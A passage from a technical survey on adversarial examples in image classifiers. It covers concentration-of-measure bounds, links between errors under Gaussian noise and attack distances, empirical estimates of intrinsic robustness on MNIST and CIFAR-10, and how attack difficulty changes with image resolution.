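exceeds 1, where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation and the α's are numbers that depend on the learned weights. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. An α above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere, and one below 0.59 causes errors on the outer sphere.

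After training on 50 million points, all 500 numbers were in the right range. After training on only one million, 325 of them were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. (A caption in the same paper gives 394 wrong numbers and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

The network can be this accurate because of concentration. On the inner sphere each z² averages 1/500, so for almost every input the sum is close to the average of the α's. If that average is about 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network classifies both kinds of input correctly. An error requires an unusual input that points mostly along axes with wrong α's. Random testing will practically never produce such an input, but an attack can search for one.

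Training did not reliably remove these errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the network further from a perfect set of α's, the attack could find errors again after 1,000 steps. Loss measures how far an output is from the desired one, and training reduces the average loss, which depends almost entirely on typical inputs. In this experiment, the average loss kept falling while the loss on the worst inputs rose.

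### Close to the best possible distance

The theorem of Gilmer and colleagues limits the average distance d(E) from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error. Round caps grow least, so they have the greatest average distance for their size. A point's height is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a cap that covers a share μ(E) of the sphere begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n. Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When the cap is small, almost all points lie outside it and their average height is close to zero, so the average distance is about the same:

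d(E) ≲ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.

(The proof sketch has an extra factor of √2, but the curve Gilmer and colleagues plot omits it and agrees with their simulations of actual caps.) In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.104 at an error rate of 1%, 0.138 at 0.1% and 0.213 at one in a million.

To see how close real networks come to this limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks. They used three designs, including an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, and five training set sizes, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and trained each combination four times. Several times during training, they estimated the error rate from a million random points and the average distance to an error by attacking 100 points.

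The three designs behaved similarly. Their errors were always almost as far from typical inputs as the observed error rate allows. Changing the shape of the error region could therefore have made these networks only slightly more robust, and any larger improvement would have required a lower error rate.

This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because they made too few errors on a million random points to estimate a rate. The first network described above was one of these, and its errors seem to be closer than its error rate requires. It made no mistakes on 10 million inner points, so its error rate there is below about 3 in 10 million with 95% confidence. At that rate the limit on the average distance to an error is 0.22, and at lower rates it is higher, but the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. A cap with that average distance would have caused nearly 300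 errors in the test. Concentration may therefore explain almost all of the weakness of the less accurate networks but only part of this one's.

### Gaussian noise around a photograph

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, but we can know the distribution of noisy copies of a single photograph by choosing the noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) took a photograph x₀ and added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The noisy copies then follow a Gaussian distribution centred on x₀. Let μ be the share of noisy copies the classifier mislabels, assuming that the noise does not change the correct label.

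Suppose first that the error region is a half-space at a distance d from x₀. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore

d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326 and d is 0.233. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this noise has a typical length of 0.1·√3,072, or 5.54. A 1% error rate under this noise thus implies an error about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

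For error regions of other shapes, the same expression instead gives an upper limit on the median distance from a *noisy copy* to the nearest error. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that median is at most −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ), which is step one of the two-step argument. In the example, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.233 of an error.

The limit does not apply to the clean photograph, x₀. A classifier could err only on images more than 5.71 from x₀. About 1% of the noisy copies are that far away, so μ is again 1%. Most noisy copies lie between 5.4 and 5.7 from x₀, so the median copy is only 0.165 from an error. The photograph is 5.71 from the nearest error, almost 25 times the distance given by the half-space formula.

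### Attacks on image networks

Ford and colleagues tested both versions of the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some networks were trained normally and others on noisy images. One CIFAR-10 network was trained with adversarial training, in which the training images include ones altered by an attack.

For clean photographs, the researchers found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the half-space prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors further away than predicted.

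The noisy-image experiment measured the median distance from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to the errors found by an attack. In all five networks, this distance was close to the theoretical limit. Adversarial training had increased it mainly by reducing the error rate in noise, which is the only way to increase it much once a network is near the limit.

The half-space prediction can be rough for a single photograph, as two examples from Ford and colleagues show. Each example is a two-dimensional slice through image space that contains a clean photograph, an error found with random noise and an error found by an attack aimed at a particular label. The boundary of the error region looked nearly straight in both slices.

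| Network | Noise (σ) | Noisy copies given the wrong label in question | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.21% ("frog") | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.1% ("miniature poodle") | 0.246 | 0.189 |

The first published prediction, 0.081, doesn't match the published error rate of 0.21%. The formula gives 0.115 at that rate and 0.081 only at 2.1%, so one of the two published numbers is probably wrong. The error the attack found is farther away than either predicted distance.

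A distance can exceed the prediction for two reasons. The attack may have missed the nearest error, since it only follows the slope from step to step. The boundary may also bend around the photograph, so that noise causes errors in many directions even though none is especially close, as in the example with a distance of 5.71.

A distance below the prediction, as in the ImageNet slice, means that part of the error region extends towards the photograph but is too narrow for much of the noise to land in it. Errors with other labels can be even closer. The ImageNet photograph shows a panda, and an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) at a distance of only 0.024. Neither deviation contradicts the isoperimetric inequality, because the inequality limits distances from noisy copies of the photograph, not from the photograph itself.

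For noisy copies with σ = 0.6, the inequality implies that errors can be more than 5 away from half of the copies only if the error rate is below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Ford and colleagues show that a change of length 5 is almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph. The ImageNet network they trained with noise at σ = 0.6 misclassified 40% of the noisy test images.

They also tested, in Gaussian noise, several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences made it harder for an attack to follow the gradient but did not remove the errors, and none improved accuracy in the noise.

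The link between noise and attacks did not hold in one case. An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits resisted small changes but made more errors on noisy images than an ordinary network. At σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It seems to have learned to turn each pixel either black or white, which cancels a small change to every pixel but not a large change to some of them. A network can therefore resist attacks on clean images without having a low error rate in noise, at least when the attacker may change each pixel only slightly.

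### Later tests of the flat boundary

Both experiments used networks from 2019 or earlier. More recent work has examined how well a flat boundary describes the errors around a photograph.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks with random changes. In a typical two-class problem from CIFAR-10, their attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. Changes up to five times as long as the successful attack caused an error on 2.6% of the images, and changes up to ten times as long caused one on 41%. For an ImageNet network, changes up to ten times as long caused errors on only 2.5%.

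They explain this with a flat boundary at distance r from the image. If a random change has a length of at most s, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½·(1 − r²/s²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and s = 10r, this chance is one in ten million. The formula explains why random changes rarely cause errors, but it predicts far fewer errors than Sutton and colleagues observed. At that rate, 2,000 attempts on an image should almost never produce an error, yet they did on 41% of the images. Either the boundary bends towards these images elsewhere, or the attack missed closer errors. A flat boundary at about 60% of the distance the attack found would give roughly one error in 2,000 attempts.

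Sutton and colleagues also found that training with random noise reduced accuracy considerably and did little to protect the networks from attack. Ford and colleagues had reported a moderate improvement from such training. The two results are not directly comparable, because a network can remain open to attack on most images even if its errors move somewhat further from them.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The networks had boundary points in all of these directions, and the distance grew only slowly from one to the next. If the error region were a single half-space, only the first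 direction would reach its boundary, because all the later ones would run parallel to it.

Photographs therefore have errors nearby in many more directions than they would if the error region were a half-space. At every boundary point that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter. This is compatible with the finding of Ford and colleagues that the adversarially trained network fitted the half-space prediction worst, because curvature describes the boundary only close to a single point. Noise samples the error region at much greater distances, where a boundary that is nearly flat at its closest point can still differ from a half-space.

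### From noisy copies to clean photographs

On these distributions, errors in random noise and errors from tiny deliberate changes are closely connected. If a network misclassifies a measurable fraction of a photograph's noisy copies, tiny deliberate changes to such copies can also cause errors, whatever the network's design. But the clean photograph is an atypical sample, because it lies at the centre of the distribution, and in high dimensions practically no noisy copy falls near the centre.

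One recent measurement suggests that results for noise can still be informative about photographs. In a 2026 comparison of many networks, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measured how far an image of purely random pixels is from the region that a network labels "truck", and how far a photograph of something else is from that region. The two distances were strongly correlated across networks, and the photographs were consistently slightly closer. However, the comparison covers only the distance to one chosen label, not how that distance depends on the error rate.

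A low error rate limits robustness on photographs only if photographs are themselves concentrated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result for spheres "a warning about geometry" and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. Gilmer and colleagues had already found a reason for doubt in MNIST, where they constructed an error region that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of the digits had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than its error rate required.

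## Measuring concentration in image datasets

The MNIST region that Gilmer and colleagues constructed suggests that images may not be very concentrated. But its average distance from the digits doesn't show how many digits lie within a given budget of the region. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for estimating this from a sample of images.

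They estimate the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier with a risk of at least ε could have:

R(ε, b) = inf { μ(E_b) : μ(E) ≥ ε }.

The remaining share, 1 − R(ε, b), is the intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness any such classifier could have. Setting ε = 1/2 gives the concentration function, α(b) = 1 − R(1/2, b). The two-step argument uses α to bound R from below, but the two steps are unnecessary if R can be estimated directly.

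Searching over classifiers is the same as searching over sets, because for any set E, some classifier mislabels exactly the points in E.

### Why a sample can mislead

Researchers have only a finite sample of photographs. Suppose they have 10,000 and draw a tiny ball around each of 500 of them, so that the balls together contain 5% of the sample. If no other photograph in the sample lies within the budget of these balls, expanding them adds no photographs, and R appears to be 5%, the lowest value possible. But a new photograph would almost never fall inside one of the original balls, so their true probability is close to zero. The same method would give a misleadingly low R for points sampled from a high-dimensional sphere, which is strongly concentrated, because the sampled points lie about 90 degrees apart.

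Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this by searching only among simple sets, such as those made from T boxes. If the sets are simple enough for the size of the sample, then with high probability the share of the sample in every one of them is within some small δ of its true probability. If this also holds for the expanded sets, the estimate satisfies

R_T(ε − δ, b) − δ ≤ estimate ≤ R_T(ε + δ, b) + δ,

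where R_T is the lowest adversarial risk among the sets made from T boxes.

The condition on the expanded sets matters because a simple set can have a complicated expansion. When the researchers tried regions defined by neural networks, they had no guarantee that the condition held, and the results on the images used in the search differed greatly from those on new images.

Using more boxes makes it possible to approximate more kinds of regions, but it requires more images. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the distribution, the estimate converges to the true R as the number of boxes, T, grows without limit, provided the sample always contains at least T⁴ images. The theorem doesn't bound the estimate's error for any particular sample. For CIFAR-10 they used up to 75 boxes, but T⁴ is already 2.56 million at 40 boxes, far more than the dataset's 60,000 images.

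The estimates of R also tend to be too high. If a search finds a region that grows little on new images, R can't be much larger than that region's adversarial risk, which rules out strong concentration. If it finds only regions that grow quickly, this doesn't establish strong concentration, because the search may have missed a region that grows less.

### Boxes and balls

In the main experiments, an attacker with budget b could change each pixel value by at most b. The distance between two images is then the largest difference in any single pixel value, and the points within a given distance of an image form a box.

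A robust error region should lie far from dense groups of images. The search ranks the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, selects a share of them with the smallest distances, and groups these into T clusters. It encloses each cluster in a box and pads the box by b on every side. The error region is everything outside the padded boxes. An image inside one of the original boxes is at least b from that region, so only images outside the original boxes count as vulnerable. The search adjusts the share of clustered images until the error region has the required risk.

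On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the search clustered 63% of the training images. The ten boxes around these clusters held about 93% of the test images.

For Euclidean distance, the error region is instead a union of balls centred on training images. The search places one ball at a time, choosing the centre and radius for which the expansion adds the fewest images.

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the regions they found with some of the most robust networks of the time. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained the networks in the two per-pixel rows below, and Lukas Schott and colleagues trained the one in the Euclidean row.

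| Dataset and budget | Region found: risk | Region found: adversarial risk | Trained network: risk | Trained network: adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance 1.5 | 1.08% | 2.12% | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is about 3% of that range. The figures for the networks come from attacks, which may miss errors, so the real gaps may be larger. But the researchers used the test images to choose the number of boxes, which may make the regions look slightly more robust than they are.

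On MNIST with the per-pixel budget, the network seemed close to the limit set by concentration. On CIFAR-10, the share of images on which it was vulnerable was 24 percentage points higher than the region required.

On MNIST, the balls also improved on the half-space method of Gilmer and colleagues by finding an error region that grew less. With a Euclidean budget of 4.74, an error region of about 1% grew to 10.1% when made of balls and to 23.4% when it was a half-space.

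These regions show that concentration alone does not force a CIFAR-10 network with a risk of 14% to be vulnerable on half of all images, but they do not provide a better network. Building a classifier that errs only in the region found would require knowing the correct label of every input outside it, including altered images that no camera would produce. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that learning such a classifier may be much harder than finding the region, or even infeasible.

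### A better search with half-spaces

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) tested the box method on a distribution whose concentration is known. Each input consisted of 784 independent Gaussian numbers, and the attacker could change every number by one standard deviation. The paper proved that, for this distance too, the regions that grow least are half-spaces, with boundaries perpendicular to a coordinate axis. An error region of 5% therefore grows to at least 26%. The box search found a region that grew from 6.2% to 89.8%, so it greatly overestimated the concentration.

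Their own method searches among half-spaces. If a half-space consists of the points x with w·x + t ≤ 0, the per-pixel distance from any point outside it is

(w·x + t) / (|w₁| + … + |w_n|).

The expanded region is therefore another half-space, and one can count the images in it exactly. The search only has to choose a direction w and a threshold t. It tries the principal components of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, and versions of these components with every entry raised to a power. For each direction, it sets t so that the half-space holds the required share of images, and it keeps the half-space that grows least. On the Gaussian test, the method found a region that grew from 5.2% to 26.4%, and it needed only about 1,000 samples to come within one percentage point of the right answer.

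The table shows how the estimates for images changed. Each entry gives the risk of the region found, then its adversarial risk. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Budget per pixel | Boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 6.00% → 14.82% | 5.34% → 6.82% |
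| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the estimated intrinsic robustness rose from 82% to 94%. This is close to the maximum, since a classifier with a risk of 5.2% can be robust on at most 94.8% of inputs. For MNIST, a region with a risk of 1.25% can have an adversarial risk of 1.75% at a budget of 0.3, so the network with an adversarial risk of 10.7% was far from the limit, contrary to the earlier conclusion.

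Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets. They add that a classifier with the error region they found may or may not be learnable.

Part of this result comes from the choice of distance, not the photographs themselves. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If they were independent Gaussian values with that standard deviation, the theorem of Prescott and colleagues would allow an error region of 5.22% to grow to only 6.7% at a budget of 8/255, close to the 6.28% measured on the photographs. When the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, a small risk does not force widespread vulnerability, even for random noise.

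The two cases differ much more clearly in Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, the balls of Mahloujifar and colleagues grew from 5.1% to 6.6% of images at a Euclidean budget of 0.98. If the pixels were independent and Gaussian, that budget would be 3.9 standard deviations, and about 99% of inputs would lie within reach of any error region that covered 5.1% of them. Photographs behave differently because their pixels vary together. For example, photographs differ enormously in overall brightness, and a small change covers only a little of that range. CIFAR-10 is therefore far from as concentrated in Euclidean distance as the theorem requires.

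The images in all of these datasets are 32 by 32 pixels or smaller. The number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy for half-spaces grows like n·log n, where n is the number of values in an image. Colour images of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 73 times as many samples as CIFAR-10 images.

### Limits from image generators

A robust region gives a lower limit on intrinsic robustness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) derived an upper limit in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. Like Fawzi and colleagues, they assumed that a smooth generator turns Gaussian numbers into images, but they gave each class its own generator and counted only real errors as successful attacks.

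Suppose that moving the Gaussian input of class i by a distance t moves the image by at most L_i·t, except on a small share δ of inputs. If the classifier's risk within the class is ε_i, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an adversarial risk within the class of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε_i) + b/L_i) − δ.

Separate generators help because a single generator has to change its output sharply between classes. For MNIST, the estimated L was 27 for a single generator and between 7.8 and 10.3 for separate generators of the digits 0 to 4. With L = 27, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives no limit for budgets below 3.

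Zhang and colleagues then trained networks on two datasets of generated images and attacked them. One dataset contained digits, and the other, ImageNet10, contained ten classes of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. On ImageNet10, the calculated limit on robustness was 83.5% at a Euclidean budget of 1, 81.8% at 2 and 80.0% at 3. The most robust network reached 68.5%, 49.1% and 27.8%. As the budget grew from 1 to 3, the limit therefore fell by 3.5 percentage points, while the network's robustness fell by 40.7.

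The calculated limits may be too low. To estimate L, the researchers compared each generated image with 2,000 others from random nearby inputs, which can miss the direction in which the image changes fastest. A larger L would raise the limit. The ImageNet10 figures also match the version of the theorem that assumes a risk of at least 15% in every class. If the same number of errors were concentrated in as few classes as possible, the limit at a budget of 2 would be about 85%. Both corrections would widen the gap between the limit and the trained networks.

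Zhang and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, which was limited to images that the generator could produce. The networks were much more robust against it, and on ImageNet10 their robustness came closer to the calculated limit. This attack is hard to optimize, so it may have missed some errors. Still, the result suggests that many of the errors near an image are images that the generator would never produce. Such errors add nothing to the risk, so we cannot predict them from the risk. This resembles the original guess of Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial inputs have extremely low probability but lie close to almost every input.

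### Errors on images with uncertain labels

The least-expanding region may be one that no trained classifier would get wrong. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two equally common Gaussian clusters, one for each label. The half-space that expands least lies on the side of one cluster farthest from the other, where the correct label is most obvious. Any reasonable classifier gets those inputs right and makes its errors between the clusters.

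R takes no account of this, because it depends only on the distribution of inputs and would stay the same if someone reassigned all the labels. Zhang and Evans therefore restrict the search to regions where the labels are uncertain. They define the uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who choose the assigned label) + (share who choose the most popular other label).

If a picture's assigned label is "cat", and 60% of people call it a cat and 30% call it a dog, its uncertainty score is 0.7. The score is 0 when everyone agrees with the assigned label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. The researchers calculated it from a dataset in which many people had labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1.

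Classifiers tend to err on images with uncertain labels. The average uncertainty was below 0.1 over the whole test set, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the errors of leading robust networks. In another experiment, Zhang and Evans let a robust network refuse to answer on the 2% of images with the most uncertain labels. Its accuracy under attack on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that roughly 85% of the excluded images had been vulnerable, compared with about 40% of all images.

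They then looked for robust error regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a risk of 8% and a budget of 8/255 per pixel, the estimated intrinsic robustness was about 82%, compared with 90% without the restriction on labels. The best adversarially trained network in their 2021 comparison also had a risk of about 8% and was robust on 66% of the images.

By these estimates, ordinary errors account for 8 percentage points of that network's 34% adversarial risk. Concentration adds 2 points, and the requirement that errors fall on uncertain images adds another 8, which leaves 16 points unexplained.

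The 82% figure comes from the best region that Zhang and Evans's search found. A better search could raise it, so their method doesn't establish that 82% is the most robustness one can hope for at this risk, as they describe it. The box method had also put the intrinsic robustness of CIFAR-10 at 82%, for a lower risk, before half-spaces raised the estimate to 94%. Without the restriction on labels, Zhang and Evans's search does much better than the box method, finding a region with 92.4% robustness at a risk of about 5%. Nobody has checked their search against a known answer with the restriction in place.

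The effect of uncertain labels also depends strongly on the assumed risk. At a risk of about 5% and the same budget, requiring uncertain labels lowered the estimate by only 1.4 percentage points, to 91.0%. A more accurate classifier might therefore face a much weaker limit, even if all its remaining errors were on images that people find ambiguous.

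## Localized image classes and rising resolution

The estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 do not rule out classifiers far more robust than any trained network. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that such a classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a set of exponentially small volume. A distribution with this property is called localized.

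Their paper calls this property "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) changed the term to "localized" for that reason, and gave an example of a distribution with both properties. Suppose each value of an input is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and a. With a = 0.5, the inputs fill only 2⁻ⁿ of the full cube, so the distribution is strongly localized. Under Hamming distance, its concentration function is still at most 2·exp(−b²/n), as it is for every a. A localized class can therefore be just as concentrated, in the sense of α, as one that fills the whole cube.

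### Why a robust classifier needs small classes

Pal and colleagues consider inputs in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, with Euclidean distance, and use the corrupted-instance definition of a successful attack. If attacks with budget b succeed on at most a share δ of all inputs, then they succeed on at most a share δ of the inputs in some class k. Let A be the region that the classifier labels k, and let S be the set of points in A that are at least a distance b from every point outside A. Attacks fail on an input of class k only if it lies in S, so S contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class.

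The volume of S follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which gives a lower limit on how much a set grows when expanded. Expanding S by b gives a set that still fits inside A, and therefore

Vol(S)^(1/n) + b·Vol(unit ball)^(1/n) ≤ Vol(A)^(1/n).

Since A fits inside the unit ball, the inequality still holds with A's volume in place of the ball's. This gives Vol(S) ≤ (1 − b)ⁿ·Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nb)·Vol(A). For n = 3,072 and b = 0.01, S fills at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of A.

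The theorem also assumes that every input lies at least b from the surface of the ball. This alone confines the inputs to a smaller ball with (1 − b)ⁿ of the total volume, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem further implies that most of class k occupies a tiny part of the region that the classifier labels k.

The 2024 version does not require this assumption. It covers attackers who may change any k of the n values in an image, and it uses Talagrand's inequality to bound the volume of S by exp(−k²/n)/(1 − Vol(A)). People can recognize photographs with a few altered pixels, and Pal and colleagues infer from this that ImageNet is localized. But for 30 altered values out of 150,528, exp(−k²/n) is 0.994, so the bound allows S to fill almost the whole cube. The bound is informative only when k exceeds about √n, which is 388 here.

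### Why separated classes are enough

Even if each class is concentrated in a set of small volume, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could share the same set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on the distance between classes. Each class k must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set S_k, and at most γ of its probability within distance 2b of the other classes' sets. Under these conditions, a classifier exists with adversarial risk at most δ + γ at budget b.

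The classifier gives the label k to every point within b of S_k that is not within b of any other class's set. Other points can get any label. If an input in S_k is more than 2b from the other sets, then after a change of at most b it is still within b of S_k and more than b from the others, so its label stays the same. At most a fraction δ + γ of each class lies outside its own set or within 2b of another.

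A distance of b between classes is not always enough, although Pal and colleagues suspect it might be. If two tight clusters are 1.5b apart, a point halfway between them is within b of both, so whichever label it gets, one cluster is open to attack.

The proof does not use the volume of the sets. The two-cluster example from the discussion of the two-step proof would work equally well with large clusters if they were far enough apart.

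In one of their examples, on a sphere, class 1 lies within 0.1 radians of a pole, with all angles from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. A classifier that checks the angle makes no errors. With a budget of 0.01, an attacker can change its answer on 10% of class 1 but on almost none of class 2, which lies mostly near the equator, about 1.5 radians from class 1. A budget of 0.1 is enough for all of class 1. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing here, because the density of class 1 has no upper limit near the pole.

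Pal and colleagues argue that classes of photographs are well separated because a small change does not turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat. The sets of dog and cat pictures may still be so complicated that no practical training method finds them. They also applied their theorem to the CIFAR-10 test images, but this shows only that a robust classifier exists for those images, and new photographs may fall between them.

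### Measuring the volume of an image class

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* examines how localization and vulnerability change with resolution. The researchers started from large images and shrank them, so that the same pictures were available at several sizes. They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
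- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten image generators, and the task is to identify the generator.

To measure localization, the researchers drew a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the principal components, and multiplied the side lengths to get the volume. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume)/n,

so the volume is exp(−λn). For VegSeed, the average λ over the classes was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. In terms of the box, the typical side (the geometric mean) shrank from 0.45 to 0.05, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Over the same range, the average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

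These estimates depend heavily on artificial images. A box around fewer than n images is flat in some directions, so it has no volume. At 96 by 96 pixels, n is 27,648, but a VegSeed class has only 300 photographs. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images for each class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a way to sample the true distribution.

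Even 30,000 images barely exceed n at the highest of these resolutions, so the thinnest sides of the box come out too short. If the values were independent and Gaussian, this effect alone would raise λ by nearly 0.4 between 32 and 96 pixels. VegSeed's λ rose by 2.1, so most of the increase probably has another cause, such as the growing similarity of neighbouring pixels. But 100 altered copies of one photograph are not independent, and nobody has measured how much that matters.

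A small λ-box is also weak evidence of separation. At 96 pixels, λ was 2.31 for the whole VegSeed dataset, not much below the 2.91 for a single class, so most of the localization is common to all the classes.

### Which theorem the measurement rules out

The bound of Shafahi and colleagues depends on U, the highest density of a class. If a class fits in a box of volume exp(−λn), U is at least exp(λn). If m is the mean squared change per pixel value, then b² = n·m, and the bound can guarantee something only when m is larger than about λ/π. This means changing a typical value by half of the full brightness range at λ = 0.80, and by 96% of it at λ = 2.91. Attacks on real networks succeed with changes hundreds or thousands of times smaller, so the bound does not explain them.

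The researchers conclude more broadly that localization violates the assumptions of theories based on concentration. This doesn't follow for the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, which depends on α. A localized distribution can still have a tiny α, as in the small cube above. No one has measured whether high-resolution photographs are concentrated in that sense.

### Attacks from 64 to 400 pixels

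For the attacks, the researchers used images with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They tested four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions. They trained four versions of each architecture: one without a defence, one with adversarial training, one with JPEG-compressed inputs and one with inputs passed through a program that removes noise. Across three datasets and four resolutions, they trained 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

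The researchers used projected gradient descent to search for the smallest change that caused a wrong answer. For each network, they reported the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to cause errors on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives some of these values in millionths. The last column gives the equivalent Euclidean distance, which is the square root of n times the mean squared change.

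| Dataset and network | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Euclidean change, 64 → 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP, no defence | 1.74 | 0.902 | 0.366 | 0.173 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, no defence | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 0.41 → 0.91 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 1.97 → 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet, no defence | 6.36 | 3.52 | 2.27 | 0.758 | 0.28 → 0.60 |
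| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.0821 | 0.0526 | 0.29 → 0.16 |
| ResynthDB, MobileNet, adversarial training | 71.1 | 37.5 | 5.01 | 0.208 | 0.93 → 0.32 |

The mean squared change fell in every row, and the researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises. They found the same trend at other success rates. The changes are very small. For the undefended ResNet-50 on Food-30 at 400 pixels, the typical change per value is a third of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so an attacker could not save the altered image exactly in that format.

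### Easier on one scale, harder on another

A color image with 400 pixels a side has n = 480,000 values, 39 times as many as one with 64 pixels a side. If the Euclidean distance to a wrong answer stayed the same, the mean squared change per value would fall 39-fold, which is the 1/n rate that concentration gives for Gaussian inputs. If it falls by less, the Euclidean distance has grown.

Excluding CLIP, each dataset has twelve combinations of architecture and defence. On VegSeed and Food-30, the mean squared change fell less than 39-fold for all 24 combinations, so each network needed a larger Euclidean change at 400 pixels than at 64. On ResynthDB, the Euclidean distance grew for all four versions of EfficientNet, but it shrank for seven of the eight versions of MobileNet and ResNet-50 and stayed the same for the eighth.

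Whether attacks get easier therefore depends on the scale. Mean squared change is fairer for comparing resolutions, because it compares the attack with the differences between images. Enlarging two photographs increases the Euclidean distance between them but not their mean squared difference. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, likewise recommend letting the Euclidean budget grow like √n, so that the change to each pixel stays equally visible. Measured by mean squared change, attacks did get easier, but for most of the networks more slowly than the 1/n rate.

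The CLIP results are harder to interpret because that classifier resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. The Euclidean distances in the table, 0.15 and 0.29, assume that the researchers measured the change before resizing, but their description doesn't make clear whether they did. If they measured it afterwards, the attacker controlled n = 150,528 values at every resolution, and the distance fell from 0.51 to 0.16. In that case, a larger n could not explain the tenfold fall in mean squared change.

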